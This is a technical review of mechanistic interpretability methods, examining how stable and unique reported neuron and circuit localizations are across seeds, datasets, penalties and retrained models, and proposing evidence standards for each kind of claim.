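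1. Delete each of the 50 images of the class with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Search for a circuit using the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each channel appears.
4. Keep a channel if the counts show with high confidence that it appears more than 95% of the time.

With a correction for testing 3,840 channels, a channel has to appear in about 98% of the 1,000 circuits to be certified as part of the circuit. The procedure also certifies a channel as outside the circuit if it almost never appears. It leaves the rest undecided and excludes them from the circuit too.

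The guarantee follows from the deletions. Any one image is missing from 60% of the random subsets, so replacing it doesn't change the circuits found from those subsets. A channel's frequency can therefore fall by at most 40 points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. Any two images are both missing from only 36% of subsets, so if both are replaced, a majority is no longer certain. With a deletion probability of p and a threshold of τ, the guarantee covers r changes as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

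This is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged". A channel whose frequency fell to 55% would keep its majority but no longer meet the 95% threshold, so repeating the procedure on the edited dataset could give a different circuit.

A higher deletion probability lets the guarantee cover more changes but leaves less data for each search. For the year task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues deleted each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which gave a guarantee against 50 changes. But the subsets then contained only one prompt on average, and about 37% of them would be empty unless the procedure excluded empty subsets.

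#### What an overlap of 0.973 measures

The full procedure was run 40 times for each of 100 image classes. The average Jaccard index between circuits from different runs was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. Two random circuits that each contained about a third of the channels, as the most accurate circuits did, would have an index of about 0.2.

Anani and colleagues present this as a remedy for the instability that Méloux and colleagues found, but the bootstrap changes the prompts, while the 40 runs all used the same images and differed only in the random deletions. The runs therefore measure variation across analysis seeds. Each channel's frequency comes from 1,000 circuits, which gives a standard error of at most 0.7 points for frequencies of 95% or more, so only channels very close to the cutoff can cross it between runs. Using 100,000 circuits per run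 would bring the overlap closer to 1 even if a different set of 50 images would have given a very different result.

A more relevant test was to repeat the search on other image collections that contained the same classes. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the circuits found on the original collection than ordinary circuits did, although results for both varied widely on one collection. This supports the idea that removing unstable units leaves a circuit that depends less on the data.

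The paper also reports that certified circuits classify 95% of images correctly, compared with 78% for the full network, and suggests that unstable channels are harmful. But it tests each circuit only on images of its own class. A damaged network that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, so the test cannot distinguish better recognition from a bias towards one class.

Filtering for stability lowers the localization percentage because it can only remove units from the set. It doesn't determine how large the original set should be. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit contains about 4,200 connections, or 12.9% of the pool. Méloux and colleagues' default settings gave a circuit of 20 connections, or 0.06%, using the same family of gradient methods and the same pool of connections.

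### Learned features depend on the analysis seed

Analysis seeds matter much more when the units are learned features. Researchers usually obtain these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoder's random starting weights influence which features it learns, so a different seed can produce a different pool of candidate units.

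Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs the two sets of features one-to-one and maximises the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once with the features' input weights and once with their output weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

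Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise. If a study finds that 50 features control a behaviour, most of them may be missing from an autoencoder trained with a different seed, and a second study using that autoencoder could not select them.

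In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. About 52% of the 16,384 features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 42%, but the autoencoders were smaller and the language model was different. The matching rule was also looser, since it compared only output weights and let several features match the same one.

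Removing the unstable features made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while removing a quarter as many stable features worsened them more. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered much the same range of activations each time. This can happen because two autoencoders can describe the same range with different features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data, where they knew the true features, but it may explain only part of the instability in real models.

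They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features largely disappeared, although many features still had convincing descriptions. Reappearance across seeds can therefore distinguish trained from random networks, which Heap and colleagues found descriptions often fail to do.

### Comparing independently trained models

None of these repetitions can show whether a model retrained from scratch would have the same localized mechanism. Testing that is harder because neuron numbers don't correspond between models. Swapping all the input and output weights of two neurons in the same layer exchanges their numbers but doesn't change the model's behaviour, because later layers still receive the same sum. Training starts from random weights, so chance largely determines which neuron takes on which role. Two retrained models could therefore use exactly the same mechanism,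 and a comparison by neuron number would still find no more overlap than expected by chance.

Neuron numbers correspond when models start from the same trained weights, so Chen and colleagues could compare safety neurons directly across five repetitions of safety training. They found an overlap above 95%. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar check with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. Neurons identified with one adapter still steered the model's behaviour after the researchers retrained the adapter with a different seed. These results show that a selected set can survive further training, but not that training from scratch would produce the same set.

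#### Matching neurons by what activates them

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds by matching neurons whose activations were correlated on the same 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. Picking the best of tens of thousands of candidates inflates the correlation, so they subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5 across the other four copies.

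In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this standard. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. The researchers acknowledge that they had no principled way to set the threshold, so these percentages also depend on a cutoff. One-to-one matching also misses cases where one neuron in one copy does what several neurons do together in another.

Localized mechanisms may recur more often than the low share of universal neurons suggests. Universal neurons tend to have large weights and to be active only on specific inputs, so studies of particular behaviours may select them disproportionately often. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that ablating these neurons had a significant effect on the model's predictions. A localization study could test whether it favours universal neurons by reporting how many of its selected neurons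 have a match in another copy of the model, compared with randomly selected neurons from the same layers.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to models with up to about 30 billion parameters. They matched neurons between model families, such as Pythia and OPT, and counted two neurons as a pair if each was the other's closest match. The number of pairs grew in proportion to the model's neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many matched neurons, so the fraction of its neurons that are matched is a third to a half as large. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

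The model families differ in training data and design as well as seed, so this is a stricter test than retraining the same model. The comparison also suggests another reason why localization percentages may fall with model size. If a behaviour depends mainly on neurons shared by many models, the fraction of a model's neurons involved could shrink even as their number grows.

#### Matching attention heads

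According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), independent training runs often learn essentially the same features in a layer, with the neurons in a different order. For attention heads, the agreement between runs depends on the layer. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy, judging similarity by how the heads distribute attention over the tokens of a prompt.

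In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of matched heads was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a similarity above zero, and choosing the best match raises it further. The 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the heads had counterparts, and the decline towards the middle layers is more informative than the values themselves. The residual stream was more similar across copies than the heads were, so a mechanism may produce the same overall result in every copy through different heads.

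Training choices also affect how similar heads are across retrained copies. When Bali and colleagues used AdamW, a training method that keeps weights smaller, heads in the deeper models were substantially more similar across copies, and performance hardly changed. A set of heads may therefore fail to recur in a retrained copy as much because of the training method as because of the behaviour under study.

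Researchers can avoid matching individual units by repeating the whole search in each retrained copy of a model and comparing the number of units, their layers and the size of their effect. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) makes this type of comparison across retrained copies of Pythia-14M and reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at a similar stage of training in every copy. Agreement across copies would support a claim that models of a certain design use a small share of their units for a behaviour. A list of specific neurons would still apply only to the copy where researchers found them and to models fine-tuned from it.

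## Correlated units and interchangeable sets

Even with one trained model and a fixed set of prompts, different sets of units may account for a behaviour equally well. A study that reports one of these sets can show that the units in it matter, but the reported percentage then describes only one of the possible sets.

### Why a sparse fit picks one of two similar neurons

Suppose the activations of two neurons, A and B, rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. In one sample of prompts, the correlation with the behaviour is 0.50 for A and 0.48 for B. In a second sample, it is the other way round. A researcher standardises all the values and fits a linear model that minimises

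½ · (mean squared error) + λ₁ · (|w(A)| + |w(B)|) + ½ · λ₂ · (w(A)² + w(B)²)

Here w(A) and w(B) are the neurons' weights. The λ₁ term is an L1 penalty, like the one in the H-Neurons study, and the λ₂ term is an L2 penalty. The elastic net uses both.

| Penalty | Weights of A and B, first sample | Weights of A and B, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only (λ₁ = 0.2) | 0.30 and 0 | 0 and 0.30 |
| L2 only (λ₂ = 0.2) | 0.27 and 0.19 | 0.19 and 0.27 |
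| Elastic net (both 0.2) | 0.17 and 0.09 | 0.09 and 0.17 |

With the L1 penalty alone, a shift of 0.02 in the correlations replaces one neuron with the other. Once A has a weight of 0.30, the correlation left for B to explain is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.195, just below the 0.2 it needs to enter the model. (If the two neurons' correlations with the behaviour are within about 0.015 of each other, this fit keeps both.)

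If A and B are exact copies, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. If that sum is 0.4, the L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron has all the weight or each has 0.2. The sum of squares falls from 0.16 to 0.08 when they share the weight equally, so the L2 penalty favours sharing. Statisticians call this a grouping effect. According to *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), strictly convex penalties have this effect but the L1 penalty does not. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) says that, in practice, an L1 fit picks fairly arbitrarily among highly correlated variables, and small changes in the data change its pick.

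This also lowers the localization percentage. If every informative neuron had nine close correlates, an L1 fit might keep one neuron from each group of ten, while an elastic net could keep all ten. An L2 penalty alone gives almost every neuron some weight, so it ranks the neurons without selecting a subset to count.

### Too little data or true redundancy

An unstable selection can have two causes. One is sampling error, which more data reduces. Suppose the true correlations with the behaviour are 0.50 for A and 0.48 for B, so A is the better predictor. If the values are normally distributed, B will have the higher sample correlation in about 23% of samples of 100 prompts, but in only about 1% of samples of 1,000.

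A study with plenty of data would select A almost every time, even though B would do nearly as well. On its own, A would explain 25% of the variation in the behaviour, and B would explain 23%.

If neurons A and B are exact copies, no amount of data can distinguish them. Software that updates the weights in a fixed order would give all the weight to the same copy on every run, so the sets selected from different bootstrap samples could overlap perfectly even though one of the selected neurons has an exact substitute. High overlap is therefore not evidence that the selected neurons are unique, and neurons aren't necessarily redundant when overlap is low.

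A more direct test is to remove the selected neurons from the pool and fit the classifier again. If the new classifier is about as accurate, the original set is not the only one that predicts the behaviour. Testing whether it is the only set that controls the behaviour requires intervening on the replacement neurons too, because later layers may not use the output of a neuron that predicts the behaviour perfectly.

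Random sets give a rougher indication of how widely a signal is spread. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) compared hallucination classifiers built on selected neurons with those built on 250 random draws from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and every number of neurons tested. The advantage was clearest with very few neurons, and random sets of a few hundred can recover much of the signal. The selected neurons are therefore unusually informative, but many others carry related information.

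### The re-test of H-Neurons

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues tested whether the H-Neurons result depends on this property of L1 fits. They used Gemma 3 4B, one of the six original models, and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They searched each model separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, starting from 2,000 questions per dataset. The searches selected 4 to 10 neurons in Gemma and 2 to 7 in MedGemma.

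They proposed five diagnostics for any claim that a few neurons account for a behaviour:

1. Check whether each selected neuron is highly correlated with an unselected one.
2. Repeat the selection on bootstrap samples and measure the overlap.
3. Fit the classifier with an L2 penalty and compare its top-ranked neurons with the L1 selection.
4. Intervene on the selected neurons and on random neurons from the same layers.
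5. Compare the neurons selected on different datasets and in different models.

The table shows Gemma's results for the first three, with the levels that the researchers treat as warning signs. They describe these levels as empirical guidelines.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
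| Average Jaccard index between five bootstrap selections | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also lead the L2 ranking | Below 50% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

All nine results are warning signs. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers detect hallucination and that the neurons affect the model's answers, but that these neurons are not the behaviour's only location. The evidence for these three conclusions varies greatly in strength.

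#### Detection

The AUROC of the Gemma classifiers was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The researchers subtract 0.5 from each and report that the results exceed the original gaps of about 0.15 on the first two datasets. The two sets of gaps can't be compared, because the original ones are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and randomly chosen neurons, while the new ones are differences in AUROC from chance. The researchers also attribute the original gaps to a different model family, although the gaps match the figures that Gao and colleagues give for Gemma-3-4B.

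A fairer comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers. The original test sets contained equal numbers of both, so their ordinary accuracy equals their balanced accuracy. Both studies trained the classifiers in the next table only on TriviaQA.

| Test set | Original accuracy | Re-test balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
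| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

Detection therefore replicates, but it was better than in the original study on only one of three datasets. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, so a question that the model declined ten times was labelled a hallucination. The original study excluded such questions. The new classifiers may thus partly detect refusals.

#### Correlation and stability

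The finding that 19 of 22 selected neurons have a close correlate lacks a baseline. The researchers calculated each selected neuron's highest correlation with any of about 348,000 others, but did not do the same for unselected neurons. If most neurons in the model correlate above 0.7 with at least one other, the finding doesn't show that L1 selection favours correlated groups.

A correlation of 0.7 is also too low to make two neurons interchangeable, because they share only about half of their variance. If a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.50 with the label, and its partner is related to the label only through what they share, the partner's correlation with the label is 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35. The highest correlations in the study ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, so some neurons probably have near-substitutes and others don't.

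The bootstrap sets overlap more than their Jaccard index of 0.47 may suggest. Two sets of ten neurons with that index share about six, whereas two random sets would almost never share any, so a core of neurons does recur. The study used only one dataset size per search, so it can't show whether the remaining variation comes from redundancy or from too few questions.

Correlation between neurons would produce low overlap with the L2 ranking, but low overlap doesn't mean the L1 choice is arbitrary. Suppose the ten strongest neurons are near-copies. The L2 penalty would put all ten at the top, while an L1 fit would keep one and select nine others that add new information. The overlap would be one in ten, as on TriviaQA, and the L1 set would be less redundant.

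#### Overlap between datasets

The TriviaQA and BioASQ searches shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open searches shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open searches shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set also shared three. Random selection would hardly ever produce such overlaps (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for four shared neurons). But that calculation assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, so a method that favours highly active neurons could produce some of the overlap without a shared mechanism.

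The strongest evidence against uniqueness is that the four-neuron classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although it shares no neurons with the classifier trained on BioASQ. Two disjoint sets of neurons can therefore both detect false biomedical answers. The classifier trained on BioASQ did better on BioASQ, with an AUROC of 0.969. But it scored only 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open, so part of its advantage may come from something peculiar to BioASQ.

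#### Intervention

For the fourth diagnostic, the researchers switched the selected neurons off or doubled their activations, and counted how many of 500 held-out questions the model answered correctly. They repeated this with five seeds.

| Intervention | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |
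| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |

On TriviaQA, disturbing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and disturbing random neurons in the same layers lowered it by 1.4. More than half of the effect would therefore come from disturbing any neurons in those layers. On BioASQ, the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while random neurons had a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising it by 1.8.

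Cavus and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for TriviaQA and of 0.026 for BioASQ, and describe the effects as significant beyond the random baseline. But they used McNemar's test to compare answers with the selected neurons off to answers with no intervention. The test checks whether answers changed from right to wrong more or less often than from wrong to right. It doesn't include the random neurons, so the p-values show that switching off the selected neurons affects accuracy, but not that these neurons matter more than others.

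The p-values may also be too small. Among 500 questions, 0.9 points is four or five questions. Even if five answers changed, all from right to wrong, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.06, so the test probably combined answers from several seeds. If the seeds reused the same questions, those answers are not independent.

The original causal claim concerned compliance, but Cavus and colleagues measured only whether trivia answers were correct. If H-Neurons promote false answers, switching them off should not make a model less accurate, yet accuracy fell on both datasets. This may be because the re-test also switched off neurons with negative weights, which are more active when an answer is true. The drop could also reflect general damage to the model, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test for.

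The re-test therefore supports the claim that a few neurons can predict false answers, and gives moderate evidence that other neurons could predict them too. It neither confirms nor refutes the claim that H-Neurons control compliance.

### Counting every circuit in a toy network

The re-test covered a handful of neurons in a model too large to search completely. In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

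Of the candidate circuits tested, 85 still computed XOR without error after everything outside the circuit was removed. Each of these circuits is sufficient in the strong sense, so sufficiency alone does not identify a single set, even when the search is exhaustive and the measurement has no sampling noise.

Each circuit's algorithm was also ambiguous. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". On average, about 536 assignments of such operations to a perfect circuit's neurons were consistent with the neurons' activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons, with at least one for each algorithm, in which swapping the neurons' values always changed the output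 as expected under that algorithm.

When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so widening them could increase the number of interpretations less sharply.

The count of 85 circuits overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Six idle connections could turn one circuit into 64. The number of circuits tied for smallest is more relevant to a localization percentage. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

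They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. These toy results show that common criteria can fail to identify a unique circuit, but they don't measure how often this happens in a language model.

### Searching for alternatives in GPT-2

Researchers cannot test every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to a circuit they have already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the name task in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty on every connection in that circuit.

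This produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, or 3.6% and 4.0% of the pool. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name higher on every prompt. The circuits were similar in size but consisted largely of different connections. They shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

The two circuits are not independent copies of the mechanism, however. When the researchers removed the first circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the remaining model contained 93% of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is silent. Either way, the experiment does not show that the intact model runs two complete mechanisms side by side.

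The researchers collected circuits from many searches and kept only the connections the circuits shared. Eleven connections were enough for over 90% accuracy, and three were enough for 86.7%. Removing any one of these three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three connections therefore seem unimportant when tested one at a time, as do units that back each other up.

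Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier reduced average accuracy on the whole task to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when the researchers split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, they found sparse, working circuits for each group without the three connections. Whether a set is necessary can therefore depend on how broadly researchers define the behaviour.

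### Different circuits with a shared core

A search can also return different circuits when nothing penalizes overlap between them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences mean that a model computes its answers differently. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The task stays the same whichever words replace the letters.

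The researchers drew the words from four bands based on how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran the search on three fresh draws of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The search tests one connection at a time by replacing its value with one from an altered prompt, and removes the connection if the prediction barely changes.

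The circuits overlapped less in larger models. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The small gap was statistically reliable, and similar gaps appeared in every model. A researcher who looked only at the lists of connections might conclude that the model has partly separate circuits for rare and common words.

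Circuits found on one draw of prompts worked about as well on another draw from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02, even though only 21% to 27% of connections in the largest model appeared in all three draws.

#### Necessary but not unique

Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to less than half a percent. Many different circuits can each be necessary as a whole if they share a connection that the behaviour needs. Suppose a behaviour needs connection A together with either B or C. Then {A, B} and {A, C} are both sufficient, but removing either set also removes A, so the behaviour disappears.

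Makou and colleagues found such a shared core. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. A stricter core, limited to connections present in all five, recovered 71% in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Requiring connections to appear in all five conditions therefore discards some that the behaviour depends on, because different searches keep different members of an interchangeable group.

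#### Connections specific to one condition

The paper also reports that connections specific to one band help nearly as much on other bands as on their own. Adding them to the strict core raised accuracy on their own band by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains on other bands were 81% to 97% as large.

In all five models, the gain on a circuit's own band equals, to two decimals, the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. But the paper reports elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing to closing that gap. The test therefore probably added every connection outside the strict core, including those that two, three or four conditions shared. Some transfer between bands would then be expected.

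As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy an answer from earlier in the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

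The main result also held for subject–verb agreement, where Makou and colleagues extracted another 75 circuits. The core shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. One of the five models did 1.9 points better on the band where its circuits were found.

#### Scores that include unselected connections

The same study shows how researchers can credit a small circuit with the performance of a much larger one. They can test a circuit by keeping only the selected connections, or by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. The second method is common, and it restores many connections that the search rejected.

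The strict core's accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% when the researchers kept only the selected connections, and from 51% to 99% when they kept all outgoing ones. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

The largest model has 80,581 connections, or about 200 per sending component. A circuit of 600 connections from 200 components would contain 0.7% of them, but the looser test would keep about 40,000, or half. Reporting the 0.7% with the accuracy from that test would greatly overstate how localized the behaviour is.

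### Interchangeable or unrelated?

Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits carry out the same computation. Mahale varied the analysis settings for the name task in GPT-2 small and concludes that different circuits are functionally unrelated, because they answered different prompts correctly. Mahale presents this as a rebuttal to the idea that a search samples from a group of equivalent circuits.

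Part of the conflict comes from how each study measures agreement. Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, counting a prompt as agreement if both circuits were right or both were wrong. But their circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of prompts. Two circuits with the same accuracy p and unrelated errors agree with probability

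p² + (1 − p)²

For accuracies of 88% and 96%, this gives 79% and 92%, almost exactly the observed range. High accuracy alone would produce this much agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that the circuits make the same mistakes.

Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts this chance agreement. Kappa was close to zero at every circuit size, even where raw agreement reached 92%. The two sets of results may therefore be similar, with one study emphasising that the circuits succeed equally often and the other that they fail on different prompts. When failures are rare, failures on different prompts are weak evidence of different mechanisms, because removing most of a network can cause occasional errors for reasons unrelated to how the intact model works.

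The circuits also differ in quality. In the name task, guessing between the two names gives 50% accuracy. Mahale's circuits ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size, so some hardly performed the task. Two circuits that both perform at chance will have a kappa near zero, whatever the model's real mechanism. Makou and colleagues chose their search threshold to balance circuit size and accuracy, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

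Finally, Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompts, keeping the search method and type of ablation the same, while Mahale changed the method itself. Changing the method can change what counts as a circuit as well as which circuit is found, so circuits could be interchangeable under one method and still differ greatly between methods. Testing this would require varying the method on a single task, keeping only circuits that reach the same high accuracy, and checking whether each still works under the ablations used to find the others.

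## What evidence each strength of claim should meet

The evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims. A classifier tested on new prompts can show that some neurons predict a behaviour, but showing that no other neurons could produce it requires searching the rest of the network. Many papers claim more than their methods can establish.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording and methods of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They distinguish three levels of claim, which are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). In 53.5% of the claims, the wording implied a higher level than the method supports. An example is writing that a layer "encodes" something a classifier can read from it. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the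 circuit" don't count as strong claims. Language models coded the claims and agreed only moderately.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers making causal claims list their assumptions, test at least one and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. In a separate audit, which also covered the main text, six of ten papers discussed their assumptions in part and four did not state them.

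### Standards for each claim

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks evidence in five levels: correlation, decodability, an effect of intervening, an effect specific to the task, and a role in the mechanism. Localization claims don't fit a single ranking, because a set of units can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. The table therefore lists the minimum evidence for each claim separately. Requirements marked "new" are proposals with no direct source in the literature.

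| Claim | Minimum evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Higher accuracy on new prompts than classifiers built on equally many matched units | Random baseline: Gao and colleagues; matching: new |
| Influence | A realistic intervention with a larger effect on new prompts than the same intervention on at least 99 matched random sets | New prompts and matched sets: Huang; minimum of 99: new |
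| Sufficiency | The whole recovery curve with all other units neutralised, and a count of any units left running | Curve: Arora and colleagues; count: new |
| Necessity | The same curve for removal, a second search for backup units, and evidence that other abilities survive | Second search: Li and colleagues; combination: new |
| Uniqueness | A failed search for disjoint alternatives, using a method that finds a planted one | Search: *All Circuits Lead to Rome*; planted alternative: new |
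| Any percentage | The count, the pool, the cutoff rule and an interval | New as a combined requirement |

The minimum is 99 random sets, although p = 0.05 can be reached with 19. With 99, up to four random sets can do as well as the selected set and the p-value is still 0.05 or less.

#### Influence

Huang's study of GPT-2 small meets most of the requirements for influence. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Huang picked the five attention heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts, then tested them on another 100. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect, nor did any of 1,000 sets matched by layer (p = 0.001 for each).

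The evidence that the effect was specific to copying was weaker. The same heads affected an arithmetic task about two-thirds as much. The difference between the tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads (p = 0.078), but the p-value rose to 0.274 in a bigger run that Huang had committed to in advance. Huang therefore claims that the heads influence the model's behaviour, but not that their role is task-specific. Arithmetic was also a poor comparison task, because the model got every question wrong.

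Huang averaged the effects of switching off single heads rather than switching off five at once, so the test would miss heads that compensate for each other. The test also used only zero ablation, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. If two reasonable replacement values give different results, a paper should report both.

Researchers should also check that the code changes only the units it is supposed to change. Huang found existing code that was meant to zero one head but acted after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads. None of the five heads that this code ranked as most important were among the top five from the corrected code.

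#### Sufficiency and necessity

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives a good example of a carefully limited sufficiency claim. The researchers held 11 of the 12 attention heads in one block at their average outputs and left the other head running. That head recovered 96% of the accuracy gained by combining two kinds of data, with an interval from 94% to 98%. The paper describes this as a test of sufficiency among that block's heads only, because the rest of the encoder kept working.

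Joshi and colleagues argue that an average effect over many prompts is not enough to show necessity, because the claim concerns what would have happened on each prompt. Researchers can test this by rerunning a network on the same prompt with the units switched off. Méloux and colleagues point out that this gives the exact effect for that prompt and replacement value. Papers should therefore report how many prompts lose the behaviour as well as the average drop. An average drop of 50% could mean that the behaviour weakens on every prompt or that it disappears on half of them.

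#### Uniqueness

To find backup units, researchers keep the selected set switched off and look for units whose effects have grown, whereas to find alternatives, they leave the set running but don't allow the method to select any of its members.

A failed search for alternative neurons is informative only if the method could have found them. Researchers can test this by splitting each selected neuron into two copies with the same input weights and half the original output weights. The network's output stays the same, but each selected neuron now has an exact substitute. If the search can't find these substitutes when the originals are excluded, its failure to find alternatives in the original network is weak evidence that none exist.

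None of these standards shows what the units compute. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that even heads that pass several common tests need further matched interventions before researchers assign them a meaning.

### Three tests for an ideal circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops formal tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects the null.

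| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | The circuit and the model perform differently |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores | The rest of the model still carries information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing any connection in the circuit has a larger effect than removing a useless one more than 90% of the time | The circuit contains unnecessary connections |

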